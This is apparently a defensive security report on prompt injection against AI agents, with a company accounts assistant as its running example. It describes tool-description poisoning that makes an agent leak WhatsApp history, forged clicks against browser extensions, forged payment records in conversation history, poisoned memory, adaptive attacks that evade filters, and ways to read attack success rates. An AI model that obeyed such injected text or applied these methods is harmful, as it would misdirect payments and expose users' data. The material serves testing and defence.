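Most of the improvement came from showing more facts. The benefit of organising them is uncertain. The adjusted estimate is 7.9 points fewer unsafe approvals, but the 95% interval runs from 19.7 fewer to 3.8 more. When a violation depended on several steps, the last two boxes did equally badly, with 7 unsafe approvals out of 30 each. On average, half the requests the volunteers saw were unsafe. In an office where one request in a thousand is hostile, people would probably miss a larger share.

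Hossain and colleagues also tried using the software behind the summary to block actions without asking anyone. For one agent, this cut the rate of violations carried out from 43.3% to 5.0%.

Asking the user to confirm an action can even help the attacker. *Invisible Ink Threats* (2026) tested injections disguised as ordinary steps of a task, and attacks succeeded 7.8% more often on average when the agent asked for confirmation. According to the paper, this happens because the user can't tell the injected step from a genuine one, and a "yes" then makes it look legitimate to the agent. But a language model simulated the users, and the researchers compared its answers with those of only three people.

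The accounts assistant's approval box should show the supplier's name and account from the ledger beside those on the invoice, and point out any difference. The approval should cover only that payee, account and amount, so that a changed request needs a new one. The payment service should also keep a refused payment blocked, whatever the assistant tries next. A practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) had refused several requests, after which the agent carried on by another route, and the practitioner couldn't tell whether it still respected the limit.

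### Tool descriptions that change after approval

*MCP Security Notification* (2025), from the security company Invariant Labs, pointed out that the Model Context Protocol assumes the tool descriptions in a model's input are honest. A malicious description can contain instructions, and the model reads the full description while the user typically sees a simplified version. Invariant Labs calls this tool poisoning.

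A poisoned tool can do harm even if the agent never calls it, because its description can change how the model uses other tools, including ones from makers the user trusts. According to Trail of Bits' *Jumping the line* (2025), a connected server can therefore do damage before the usual security checks take effect.

Six days after its first report, Invariant Labs published *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025), a demonstration that combined a poisoned tool description with a change made after approval.

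1. The user connects an agent to a genuine WhatsApp connector and to a second server, which offers a harmless tool for trivia. The user approves the tool.
2. The next time the second server starts, it supplies a different description, with instructions about how to send WhatsApp messages. The agent software doesn't tell the user about the change.
3. When the agent next sends a WhatsApp message, the model follows the new description. It addresses the message to the attacker and adds the user's chat history.
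4. An approval box appears. It shows a phone number where the user would expect a name, and what looks like a short greeting. The chat history is further to the right, out of view, and the box hides its scrollbar.

A sandbox around the second server wouldn't have helped, because the server only described a tool. The list of tools the agent called would look normal, since it used only the genuine WhatsApp connector. The evidence is in the arguments of the call, so an investigator has to compare the recipient in the log with the one the user named. Invariant Labs gives no success rate, and agents have changed since April 2025, so the demonstration shows that this attack is possible but not how often it would work today.

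Invariant Labs recommends pinning as a fix. When the user approves a tool, the agent software stores a hash of its description, a short fingerprint computed from the text. If the hash later differs, the software refuses to load the tool until someone has reviewed it again. Pinning doesn't catch a description that was malicious from the start, so someone has to read the full text once. It also covers only the description, so if another company runs the server, it can change what the tool does without changing the description.

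According to the boundary record for the accounts assistant, the developers keep the connector at a fixed version and read the changes before updating. This works while the connector runs on the company's own machines. If it moves to the vendor's servers, the developers no longer control the version, so the scaffolding should check at the start of every session whether the tool descriptions have changed. The developers can test this check by changing one harmless word of a description in the test copy. If the assistant loads the tool without a warning, the check isn't working.

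### Requests that the user never made

Other programs on the same computer may be able to use the user's login, but the software around an agent often assumes that a request arriving through that login comes from the user.

Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser extension, has had this problem more than once. In April 2026, the security firm LayerX found that the extension accepted commands from any script running on the website claude.ai, including scripts added by another extension. In May, Anthropic restricted these commands to nine fixed tasks. Manifold Security then found that a rogue extension could still start those tasks. According to The Hacker News (2026), a click on a certain button starts a task, and Claude for Chrome didn't check whether a person or a script had clicked it. Three of the tasks read the user's Gmail, latest Google document or calendar. Malwarebytes' *Claude for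 Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail* (2026) explains that the earlier fix limited which tasks could be requested without restricting who could request them.

The attacker needed an extension that could already run scripts on claude.ai, which is a serious foothold. In the default mode, the user also had to approve the task before Claude read anything. If the user had switched on "Act without asking", the task ran silently. Manifold rated the severity at 7.7 out of 10 with approval and 9.6 without.

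Manifold reported the flaw on 21 May. Anthropic acknowledged the report the next day and closed it, saying it was already tracking the underlying problem under LayerX's earlier report. The Hacker News examined version 1.0.80, updated on 7 July, and confirmed the flaw was still there. As of 14 July, there was no patch. Anthropic's later announcement, *Claude in Chrome is generally available*, doesn't mention the flaw. The low attack rates in that announcement are for injections in web content, which is a different problem.

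According to the announcement, the extension now runs actions without approval if a classifier finds them safe and consistent with what the user asked for. If the extension still accepts forged clicks, the classifier may be comparing the agent's actions with the attacker's request. A company that uses the extension should ask Anthropic whether it has fixed the click check. Until Anthropic confirms a fix, the company should keep manual approval on and restrict which other extensions can access claude.ai.

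*ThisBash Escape* (Weizman, 2026) reports a related flaw in Claude Dispatch, a feature that sends tasks from a phone or browser to an agent on the user's computer. A browser extension could send commands as though the user had written them, and it also clicked the "Allow" buttons. Approval prompts offer no protection if an attacker can answer them. Anthropic accepted the report as valid and said it would retire Dispatch, aiming for the end of October 2026. Weizman, whose employer sells security for extensions and agents, argues that other Claude features share the flawed design of treating a logged-in web session as proof that the user authorised a command.

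The general fix is for the receiving software to check who is calling it. Browsers already distinguish a person's click from a script's, and Manifold proposes adding a single line that rejects clicks from scripts. Version 0.2.1 of one WhatsApp connector fixed a similar fault. Earlier versions required no credentials, so any program running under the user's account could send messages and read the user's files through the connector, according to *CVE-2026-46555* in OSV, a public vulnerability database.

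The accounts assistant's record lists the company login as the protection for the employee's request. A login shows whose session it is, but not that the employee wrote the request, so the entry should read "partial". IT support can check this by sending a request to the test copy from a script in a logged-in browser. In live use, nobody will notice a forged request unless employees can review the requests made in their names and spot any they don't remember making. Managers should approve large payments on a separate device, where an extension in the clerk's browser can't click for them.

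### Forged history and poisoned memory

A model's only record of what happened earlier in a conversation is the text the scaffolding passes to it. If an attacker can add a false event to that text, the agent may act as though the event had happened.

Amit (2026), in *From Recon to Free Flights*, works through an attack of this kind on Varda, a fictional travel agent that he designed to resemble real ones. Varda must not book a flight without a successful payment on record, but it looks for that record in the conversation history. The attacker asks Varda about its procedures and watches what it refuses, and so learns this rule, the names of the tools and the format of a payment result. He then inserts a forged payment result into the history, and Varda books the ticket. The attacker here is the customer, and the victim is the travel company. Amit, a researcher at the security company Akamai,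 explains the weakness but gives no success rate for the attack.

There is some evidence that real models can be misled about where text comes from. Ye and colleagues put one fixed command into 212 templates and measured how strongly each model's internal activity classed the text as the user's. Templates that simply declared the text to be from the user made up 24% of the set but all of the top 5% on this measure. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) lists fake user and assistant messages among the strategies people tried in a large public competition. In a second WhatsApp experiment, Invariant Labs used one incoming message, and no malicious server, to get an agent to leak the user's contacts. The message had to imitate the format of the data around it so that the rest of its text seemed to come from outside the message.

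Ordinary software design can fix part of the problem. Some chat applications send the whole conversation back to the server with every new message, which lets anyone who controls the browser alter the history. The server should keep its own copy, with tool results that no user can edit. Even then, the model may treat a forged receipt in an email as genuine.

Memory carries the problem into later sessions. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) lists poisoned memory among four kinds of attack on agents that research teams published within about ten days in July 2026. The accounts assistant could be attacked this way through the ledger comment that it saves on Monday and reads on Tuesday. By then, nothing in the comment shows that the words came from a supplier. The failure is hard to investigate because the payment goes wrong on Tuesday, in a session that contains no hostile email.

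Each saved note should therefore record who wrote the original text, the date and the session. The scaffolding should trust the note no more than it trusted that source, and staff should be able to delete every note that came from one sender. Some facts, such as suppliers' bank details, don't belong in memory at all. The ledger already holds them, so a note would either repeat the ledger or mislead the assistant. To test the memory, the mail team can send an email with a harmless false fact, such as a supplier's preference for a particular greeting, and check whether the assistant uses that greeting in a new session.

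### Making the back end check for itself

Varda's forged payment would fail if the booking system looked up the transaction number in the payment database. Amit recommends that the system behind every tool validate its own inputs, and that the model never make the final decision about whether something has happened. Besides forged history, these checks help against careless approvals, changed tool descriptions and false memories. All of these do their damage through tool calls, and the system that receives a call can check facts without knowing what went wrong earlier.

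For the accounts assistant, the payment service would make these checks.

| What the assistant's tool call implies | What the payment service looks up |
|---|---|
| An accounts clerk asked for this | Whether the session belongs to a clerk who may request payments |
| A manager approved it | Whether the approval system holds an unused approval for this payee, account and amount |
| The company owes the money | Whether an unpaid invoice matches an order and a delivery |
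| The account is the supplier's | Whether the ledger holds that account for that supplier |
| The amount is right | Whether it matches the order and stays within the limit |

The team can test all of this without a language model by sending the test copy of the payment service well-formed calls that each have one thing wrong: an invented approval number, an invoice that the company has already paid, or an account that isn't in the ledger. The service should refuse every call.

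Like the rule about ledger accounts, these checks work only if the assistant can't change the records they rely on, which now include orders and deliveries. A company that doesn't record deliveries has nothing to compare an invoice with, so it may have to start recording them before it can let an agent pay bills.

Back-end checks also help much less with requests to read data than with payments. When a forged click gets an agent to open the user's mailbox, the login is valid, the user is entitled to read the mail, and there is no amount or payee to check, so the mail server has no basis for rejecting the request. The company can only limit what such a request exposes, for example by giving the accounts assistant access only to the suppliers' mailbox.

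## Testing the defences with an attacker who adapts

A team can test the payment service with a short list of faulty calls, because the service applies the same rules to every call. Whether the email filter catches an injection, or the model resists it, depends on the wording, so testing them with a fixed list of attacks shows little about how they would handle other attacks.

Attacks written for a particular model can succeed far more often than a benchmark's standard attacks. In January 2025, *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), described tests of an agent running on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was then among the models that best resisted the attacks supplied with AgentDojo. The strongest of those attacks succeeded 11% of the time. Testers from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then wrote new attacks for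 this model, using a random sample of tasks from AgentDojo's simulated office. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time on office tasks that the testers had held back. The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's three other environments, although they weren't written for them.

### How an attack adapts

Most adaptive attacks repeat a cycle that Nasr and colleagues divide into four steps. The attacker proposes candidate texts, scores them by trying them on the defended system, selects the most promising, and updates the approach before proposing more. The four methods in their study differ mainly in how they produce the candidates. In human red-teaming, people write them. In a search attack, a language model rewrites earlier candidates based on their scores. Reinforcement learning retrains the attacking model to produce more of whatever has worked. Gradient-based attacks calculate which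 changes to the text would push the target model towards the output the attacker wants, which requires access to the model's weights.

Candidate attacks are hard to score, because an attacker who learns only that they all failed can't tell which came close to working. For their search attack, Nasr and colleagues therefore fed back the agent's output and had another model rate each candidate from 1 to 10.

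An attacker can sometimes adapt just by changing the method. Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, tested eight defences, including a filter that flags text to which a language model assigns a low probability. Gradient-based attacks often produce gibberish, and the filter caught 65% of it. When the researchers switched to a method that produces readable text, the filter caught 1%.

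The study's adaptive attacks succeeded more than half the time against each of the eight defences. On one of the two models tested, the original attack had succeeded only 9% of the time with no defence, so the optimised text also overcame the model's own resistance. But the study used only 100 cases and two small open models, gave the attacker full access to both model and defence, and didn't measure how well the defended agents did their tasks when not under attack.

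### Twelve defences against strong attackers

Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, repeated the exercise on a larger scale in a paper that came out in October 2025 and appeared at the USENIX Security conference in 2026. They tested 12 published defences, ten against prompt injection and two against jailbreaks, and attacked each with whichever of their methods seemed most likely to break it.

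The two prompt-wording defences against injection, spotlighting and sandwiching, show how misleading a test with a fixed attack can be. AgentDojo's own attack succeeded as little as 1% of the time against them, and the search attack more than 95% of the time. Both figures depend on the model. The 1% comes from spotlighting on Meta-SecAlign, a model already trained to resist injections. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the fixed attack succeeded 28% of the time with spotlighting and 30% without it. On GPT-5 Mini, the search attack succeeded 47% of the time with spotlighting, 69% with sandwiching and 75% with no added defence.

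Training and filters did little better. Meta-SecAlign's developers had reported an attack success rate of 2% on AgentDojo, and the search attack raised it to 96%. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent's model, the attack got past each of three filters (ProtectAI, PromptGuard and Google's Model Armor) at least 90% of the time. It succeeded least often against PIGuard, at 71%, but that filter also cut the share of tasks the agent completed when there was no attack from 74% to 39%.

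In the tests by He and colleagues described earlier, adaptive attacks got past Meta-SecAlign only 12.5% of the time. The strength of the attacks differed, as well as the models and cases. Buyers therefore learn very little from a vendor's claim that a product has withstood "adaptive attacks" unless they know which attacks were used and how many attempts the attacker had.

Attackers also do better when they know how the defence works. Without any information about MELON, the search attack succeeded against it 76% of the time on one model. The rate rose to 95% once the attacking model had a description of how MELON compares two runs and wrote injections that took effect in only one of them.

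More than 500 people took part in the human red-teaming, an online contest with $20,000 in prizes. Of the 29 scenarios that both the contestants and the search attack attempted, the search broke 69%, while every one was broken by at least one contestant. This comparison favours the contestants, because many of them tried each scenario and the search had one run. Only three contestants attempted all 29. The best of them broke 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

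All these results concern defences designed to recognise or ignore injected instructions. Nasr and colleagues left out CaMeL and similar designs because the attack could not have succeeded in most of their scenarios.

### A cheaper attacker

AutoDojo, the benchmark from Ma and colleagues, includes system-level defences and uses a much weaker attacker. It first ranks known attacks by how often they succeed. A language model (Gemini 3.1 Pro in the main tests) then reads the ranking, infers what kind of defence might be active, and writes one new injection. AutoDojo plants the injection in a document and runs the agent on several user requests that involve reading it. The only feedback the attacker gets is the number of runs in which the injection succeeded. After six rounds, AutoDojo reports the best new injection.

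Counting how often an injection succeeds across several requests partly solves the scoring problem, because an injection that works twice is a better starting point than one that works once.

Ma and colleagues tested ten defences on five main models. The table gives the results for an agent running on GPT-4o-mini in 389 AgentDojo scenarios covering banking, travel and Slack. "Reminder" puts a warning before every tool output, and DataFilter is a model that removes injected instructions from the output.

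| Defence | ASR, fixed attack | ASR, AutoDojo | Clean utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.6% | 52.4% | 66.7% |
| Reminder | 39.3% | 40.4% | 68.4% |
| Spotlighting | 51.7% | 46.8% | 59.6% |
| PromptGuard | 54.2% | 49.4% | 63.2% |
| PIGuard | 0.0% | 28.0% | 43.9% |
| ProtectAI | 7.2% | 15.4% | 47.4% |
| DataFilter | 12.6% | 33.4% | 64.9% |
| Progent | 8.2% | 7.7% | 63.2% |
| DRIFT | 2.6% | 6.4% | 49.1% |
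| CaMeL | 0.0% | 0.0% | 26.3% |
| ROPE | 6.4% | 4.4% | 59.6% |

In several rows AutoDojo did worse than the fixed attack because Ma and colleagues required it to report a newly written injection, even when an old one worked better. A real attacker could use either, so he could expect at least the higher of the two figures.

PIGuard's result is the most instructive for a buyer. It stopped every fixed attack but let through more than a quarter of AutoDojo's adaptive ones, and it also prevented the agent from completing about a third of its ordinary tasks. In the banking scenarios, which are closest to the accounts assistant's work, the attack success rate against PIGuard rose from 0% with fixed attacks to 56.3% with AutoDojo's, not far below the 67.4% for an agent with no defence.

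In one of the banking runs, for example, a user asked the agent to pay a bill saved in a file. PIGuard deleted most of the fixed attack from the file, and the attack failed. AutoDojo's injection looked like ordinary payment details with a notice that the account had changed, and no sentence in it read like an instruction to the model. PIGuard did not remove it, and the agent paid the attacker and reported the bill as paid.

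The system-level defences kept attack success below 10% under both attacks, but they reduced the agent's ability to do ordinary tasks by very different amounts. With CaMeL, no attacks succeeded on this model, but the agent completed only 26.3% of ordinary tasks. Progent and ROPE lowered ordinary task completion by 4 and 7 percentage points. These losses don't generalise to other work. On AgentDyn, a second benchmark with more open-ended tasks, the same agent completed 46.7% of tasks with no defence, 43.3% with ROPE and 6.7% with Progent.

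ROPE and AutoDojo come from the same research group, so ROPE's good results need an outside check. The figures for attack success against Progent and DRIFT may also be too low because, to save money, Ma and colleagues let the attacker practise on versions that used a cheaper helper model than the ones in the final test.

### Requests that leave more to the document

Ma and colleagues also sorted the results by how much the user's request left to outside content. They add fully specified requests, such as a dictated change of address, to param-open requests (which leave the details to the document) and action-open ones (which leave the action to it too). The table shows AutoDojo's success rates on GPT-4o-mini, with the number of scenarios in brackets. CaMeL, which isn't in the table, stopped all the attacks.

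| Defence | Fully specified (127) | Param-open (238) | Action-open (24) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.3% | 60.5% | 79.2% |
| PIGuard | 17.3% | 31.1% | 54.2% |
| ProtectAI | 3.9% | 18.5% | 45.8% |
| DataFilter | 20.5% | 38.2% | 54.2% |
| Progent | 3.1% | 10.1% | 8.3% |
| DRIFT | 3.9% | 8.0% | 4.2% |
| ROPE | 3.1% | 4.6% | 8.3% |

The fixed attack shows the same pattern on an undefended agent (43.3%, 63.9% and 87.5%), so the pattern isn't caused by AutoDojo. If a user has told the agent to do whatever a document asks, an injection can look like another item in the document, leaving little for a filter that looks for commands to detect. Progent and DRIFT often permit only read-only tools for such requests, which stops the attack but can also prevent the agent from completing the task.

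The action-open column comes from only four user requests, and 54.2% is 13 of 24 cases. AgentDyn has 114 action-open cases, and the ordering is the same in two of its three groups of tasks but not in the third, a set of everyday errands. Ma and colleagues suggest that the agent took much the same steps on every errand, so it encountered about the same number of injections whatever the user had asked for.

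Most requests to the accounts assistant are param-open, but a clerk who types "deal with today's supplier emails" has made an action-open request. The company should test the requests its staff actually make, in roughly the same proportions, because a test using only dictated instructions would give a much better score.

### Are such attackers realistic?

Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power and, for the filters, the filter's own confidence score. A dishonest supplier has neither, which may limit how far their results apply to an ordinary company. They explain that they wanted to know whether each defence works, not how much effort it takes to break. They compare this with cryptography, where a system counts as secure only if breaking it would take more computation than anyone has, a standard that a defence fails if it can be broken in a day on a cluster of rented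 processors.

This is a good reason not to call a defence secure, but a company also wants to know whether attackers will make the effort. AutoDojo's results are more useful for judging that, because its attacker sees no scores and has only six rounds. Its success rate against PIGuard was already 26.0% after two rounds, and reached 30.8% when it was given twelve. Cheaper attacking models did nearly as well as Gemini 3.1 Pro, at 24.9% and 26.2%. When Ma and colleagues showed the attacker PIGuard's scores and the reason for each failure, the success rate fell from 28.0% to 23.4%, because the attacking model focused on getting past the filter and wrote text that no longer worked on the agent.

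Six rounds still means more than six attempts, because each round covers several user requests. A supplier could hardly send that many strange invoices to one company, but he could practise first on his own copy of the product or on another model, and then send a single invoice. CAISI's attacks had also worked in environments that their writers hadn't used to develop them. Limiting repeated attempts in the live system therefore helps, but it can't stop an attacker from practising elsewhere.

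A stronger objection is that AutoDojo's five main models are small or inexpensive and well behind the best available in late 2026. Some also resisted attacks far better than GPT-4o-mini. On Claude Haiku 4.5 with no defence, the fixed attack succeeded 0.3% of the time and AutoDojo 1.8%. Adding PIGuard reduced AutoDojo's success rate to 0.8%, but clean utility dropped from 70.2% to 47.4%. Most of the protection in such a case comes from the model, and a team that tested only the defended version might credit the filter instead.

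Ma and colleagues ran one check on a stronger model, DeepSeek-v4-Pro. PIGuard again stopped every fixed attack, but AutoDojo still succeeded 8.2% of the time. The gap between fixed and adaptive attacks was smaller on this model, so the 28.0% is not a reliable estimate for an agent running on a current leading model.

### People against thirteen models

A public contest tested stronger models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1. Gray Swan, which runs such contests, organised it with the UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers. They and CAISI published the results in March 2026. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* reports that 464 people attempted about 272,000 attacks on 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. In most scenarios, an attack counted as a success only if the agent carried out the harmful action and gave the user no sign of it in its final answer.

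Every model failed at least once. The share of attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Contestants succeeded at least once against Opus in 13 of the 37 scenarios and against Gemini in all 37. A model's general capability was a poor guide to its resistance. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 scored similarly on a test of scientific knowledge, but attacks on Gemini succeeded almost twice as often.

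The organisers re-ran a selection of the successful attacks on other models. The 44 selected attacks that had worked on Opus succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on the other models, depending on the model. Attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, never worked on Opus. Attackers who want a single text that works on many models should therefore practise on the most resistant model available, and so should testers. A test that reuses attacks written for an old or weak model will make a newer one look safer than it is.

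Contestants could see the conversation up to the injection and knew which action they had to cause. Because real attackers usually know less, the paper calls its rates an upper bound for attacks within a single turn. That is true of the access contestants had, but more skilled attackers, or the same ones with more time, would have broken more scenarios.

CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* argues that contests are especially useful for models that already resist the known fixed attacks, since those attacks can no longer distinguish between them. An earlier contest, described in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025), collected 1.8 million attacks on 22 models, of which more than 60,000 succeeded. The newer contest now runs repeatedly, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists rounds up to August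 2026. The report also lists a public bounty for injections that work on production agent harnesses. The bounty is more relevant to a buyer because a harness includes the software around the model.

### A test for one deployment

A company can run a smaller test on a copy of its own agent. For the accounts assistant, it would go as follows.

1. Write down the attacker's access and knowledge. Here he is a dishonest supplier, who writes the whole invoice and sees any payment that reaches his account. The testers should also know which defences are running, even if a supplier might not, because secrecy is a weak thing to rely on. *GreyZone* (2026), a benchmark of ten independently built agent applications, is a useful model for this step. Each of its 46 attack scenarios states the security policy, the attacker's objective and the limits on what he may do.

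2. List the harms and score each one separately. When CAISI tried five malicious tasks, the average success rate was 57%, but some tasks succeeded far more often than others, and they ranged from sending a harmless email to running a malicious program. For the accounts assistant, the list would include a payment to the wrong account, a copy of the ledger sent outside, and a phishing message to another supplier. The team should also try each attack more than once, because a model may respond differently each time. With 25 tries, CAISI's average rose to 80%.

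3. Attack the whole system in the configuration that will go live, including the filter, the model, the payment rules and the approval step. A text that gets past the filter may fail to persuade the model, so separate scores for the parts don't add up to a score for the system. Run the same attacks with the added defences switched off as well, which shows how much they contribute. If people approve payments, record what reached the approver separately from what the approver let through.

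4. Let each attempt learn from the last. Published attacks are a good starting point, and an automated search can then revise them, as in AutoDojo, whose code is public. Develop the attacks on some of the clerks' requests and measure them on others, as CAISI did. Otherwise the result may apply only to the requests that the attacker practised on.

5. Give the most promising failures to skilled people. Ability varies a great deal. In the 2026 contest, the organisers found five families of attack that worked across several models and scenarios, and four of the five each came from a single person. Two good testers are therefore probably worth more than twenty colleagues with an afternoon to spare. For comparing configurations, the automated attacker is better, because it can make the same number of attempts on each. In the contest that Nasr and colleagues ran, a larger share of attempts on Gemini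 2.5 Flash succeeded with PromptGuard than without it (23.8% against 9.3%). The filter is unlikely to have helped the attackers, so the difference probably reflects who tried which version and how hard.

6. Measure clean utility with exactly the same settings. If the developers make the filter stricter after an attack, they should run the ordinary tasks again before they report the lower attack rate.

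7. Check the successes by hand, along with a sample of the failures. Automated attackers exploit mistakes in the scoring. In one of Nasr and colleagues' tests, where success meant getting the model to produce a certain phrase, the attacker raised its score simply by repeating the phrase many times. *GreyZone* found that an agent's replies were not enough to establish what had happened, so for the accounts assistant the testers should look at the test bank, the outbox and the ledger. Failures can mislead too. Ma and colleagues dropped AgentDojo's office tasks because in more than half the cases the agent completed neither the user's task nor the attacker's, and an agent that never gets as far as the invoice has not resisted anything.

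8. Decide beforehand when to stop. The plan might allow 1,000 automated attempts and three days of a skilled tester's time for each harm, with an early stop only after a success that someone has checked. Without such a rule, a team under pressure to launch will tend to stop when the result looks good. A quiet spell is a poor reason to stop. Nasr and colleagues' search usually levelled off after 100 to 200 attempts, but people then broke scenarios that it had not. In the 2026 contest, successes kept rising roughly in line with the number of attempts, even for the most resistant models.

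When an attack succeeds and the developers fix the defence, they need to test it again with new attacks. They might retrain the filter on the attacks that got through, for example, but Ma and colleagues point out that AutoDojo would then run again and look for whatever the new filter misses. Repeating the old attacks would show only that the filter now recognises them.

If the budget runs out with no success, the company has learned that this much effort by these testers was not enough. Willison (2026) discussed a case where 6,000 attempts failed. He accepted that training had made leading models much harder to attack, but wrote that the failures did not guarantee safety against a more sophisticated attacker. He still advised against deploying any system in which an injection could do irreversible damage. The accounts team should therefore record the number of attempts, the testers' skill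 and what they knew, and keep the limit on payments even if every attack fails.

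## Reading an attack success rate

One model can have several attack success rates. Contestants in the 2026 public contest succeeded in 0.5% of their attempts on Claude Opus 4.5. In another Gray Swan test, a single "very strong" attack on the same model succeeded 4.7% of the time, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. Anthropic's automated attacker succeeded 8.0% of the time against the model in a browser without safeguards. All three figures can be correct, because the attacks and the tasks were different. A team that has tested its own agent knows how many attempts its testers made and what they knew, but it has to look for these details in the notes to a vendor's figure.

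Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published on 24 July, is a good document to practise on because it gives enough detail for a reader to redo much of the arithmetic. A system card is a developer's account of how it tested a model before release.

### Attempts and scenarios

Anthropic's coding test had 40 scenarios. Shade, an automated attacker built by Gray Swan, made 200 attempts in each, or 8,000 in all. About 45 attempts (0.56%) succeeded against Opus 5 with no added safeguards and with "thinking" on (the model writes out its reasoning before it acts). These successes fell in 13 scenarios, so Shade broke 32.5% of the scenarios at least once.

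The table gives the main results for Opus 5 and its predecessor, all with thinking on. In the computer-use test, the model operates a screen by clicking and typing. The safeguards in the coding and computer-use tests are what Anthropic calls probes, which inspect each tool result before the model acts on it. The safeguard in the browser test is auto mode, which combines the probes with a classifier that can block a tool call.

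| Test | Model | Attempts per scenario | No added safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Opus 4.8 | 200 | 7.03% of attempts, 23 of 40 scenarios | 2.09%, 15 of 40 |
| Coding | Opus 5 | 200 | 0.56%, 13 of 40 | 0.18%, 4 of 40 |
| Computer use | Opus 4.8 | 200 | 7.14%, 7 of 14 | 5.11%, 8 of 14 |
| Computer use | Opus 5 | 200 | 0.54%, 1 of 14 | 0.25%, 1 of 14 |
| Browser | Opus 4.8 | 10 | 31.5%, 81 of 129 | 0.08%, 1 of 129 |
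| Browser | Opus 5 | 10 | 3.70%, 11 of 129 | 0%, 0 of 129 |

Opus 5 has almost the same attempt-level attack success rate in coding (0.56%) as in computer use (0.54%), but the successes are distributed very differently. In computer use, all 15 or so came from one of the 14 scenarios, where about 7.5% of attempts worked. In coding, the 45 successes came from a third of the 40 scenarios. The attempt-level rate doesn't show this difference, because it would be the same if all 45 had come from a single scenario or been spread across all 40.

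Which rate matters more depends on the attacker. Anthropic points out that one injected text on a public web page can reach every agent that reads the page. This attacker doesn't care which agents obey, so the attempt-level rate is more useful. If 100,000 agents read the page and 0.5% obey it, the attacker has 500 victims. A dishonest supplier has one target and can practise beforehand, so the scenario-level rate is a better guide to that risk. Both rates cover only attacks. The 0.56% is a share of hostile attempts, so a company's risk also depends on how much hostile email it receives.

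Scenario-level rates also rise with the number of attempts. The attacker had 200 tries per scenario in coding and 10 in the browser, so the 32.5% rate in coding can't be compared with the 8.5% (11 of 129) in the browser.

The denominator needs checking too. For the Opus 4.5 browser figures, Anthropic counted only attacks that the model encountered. For the 2026 browser test, it selected environments in which the agent always views the attack. Both choices are sensible, but a vendor who also counted runs in which the agent never opened the hostile page would report a lower rate for the same defence.

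Shade's attacks for the coding figure were developed against an earlier set of models, on the same 40 scenarios used in the test. Anthropic then transferred the attacker to newer models, including Opus 5. Attacks developed on one model often work less well on another, so some of the fall from 7.03% to 0.56% may come from the attacks being out of date. Anthropic's earlier system cards reported a live bug bounty in which people attacked the newest model directly, but the bounty for Opus 5 was still being set up when its card came out.

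A low attack success rate in one setting is weak evidence of a low rate in another. Attacks on Claude Mythos 5, a more restricted Anthropic model, succeeded in 0.45% of attempts in coding and 29.7% in the browser, both without added safeguards. According to VentureBeat, Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment, but a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model was operating a computer through its screen.

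### What repeated attempts do to a small rate

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that all k attempts fail is (1−p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is 1−(1−p)^k. With p at 4.7%, that is 38% after 10 attempts and 99% after 100. The Gray Swan test of Opus 4.5 measured 33.6% after 10 attempts and 63% after 100.

The same comparison works for any test that reports success rates for both one attempt and several. The GPT-5.6 Sol row below and the Opus 5 row above the coding test come from a newer Gray Swan benchmark in Anthropic's card.

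| Model and test | One attempt | Number of attempts | Formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, earlier Gray Swan test | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5, earlier Gray Swan test | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, newer Gray Swan benchmark | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Opus 5, newer Gray Swan benchmark | 0.2% | 15 | 3% | 2.0% |
| Opus 5, coding | 0.56% | 200 | 67% | 32.5% |
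| Opus 5, computer use | 0.54% | 200 | 66% | 7.1% |

The formula's estimates are too high in every row because it wrongly assumes that all scenarios are equally hard. If 37% of the scenarios in the Opus 4.5 test could never be broken, and each attempt on the other 63% had a 7.5% chance of success, the average success rate for one attempt would be 4.7%. The attacker would break 34% of the scenarios within 10 attempts and 63% within 100, which is close to the measured result. The early attempts would break many of the vulnerable scenarios, so most later attempts would be made on scenarios that can't be broken.

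This split is invented, and others would fit too. If each attempt on the hard 37% of cases had a 1 in 10,000 chance of succeeding, the results at 100 attempts would look almost the same, but an attacker with 10,000 attempts would break about 86% of all cases. So the 63% shouldn't be read as the most an attacker could break with more attempts.

The formula is still useful when a vendor publishes only a single-attempt rate. If the attacker doesn't learn from his failures, differences between scenarios can only make the true figure lower than the formula's, so the formula gives a cautious estimate. An attacker who does learn may succeed more often than this estimate, because his later attempts are stronger.

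For the accounts assistant, the team has to estimate the number of attempts an attacker gets (k) as well as the chance that each one succeeds (p). If the mail team blocks a sender after three odd invoices, an attacker with a 0.56% chance per attempt has about a 1.7% chance of succeeding at least once. The block doesn't stop an attacker from practising elsewhere first.

### What a zero is worth

With auto mode on, no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in any of the 129 browser scenarios. The Decoder reported this under the headline *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, but the result is for Opus 5 combined with auto mode. Without safeguards, attacks succeeded in 11 of the scenarios. Claude Cowork, the product in which Anthropic ran the test, always uses the probes, but some users run it without auto mode, a configuration that neither column of the browser results covers.

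Even for the configuration tested, zero successes in 129 scenarios don't show that the attack success rate is zero. If a share p of all such scenarios were breakable, the chance of drawing 129 that all held would be (1−p)^129. This falls to 5% when p is about 2.3%, so the upper limit on the rate is about 2.3% at 95% confidence. Dividing 3 by the number of scenarios gives a quick approximation of this limit.

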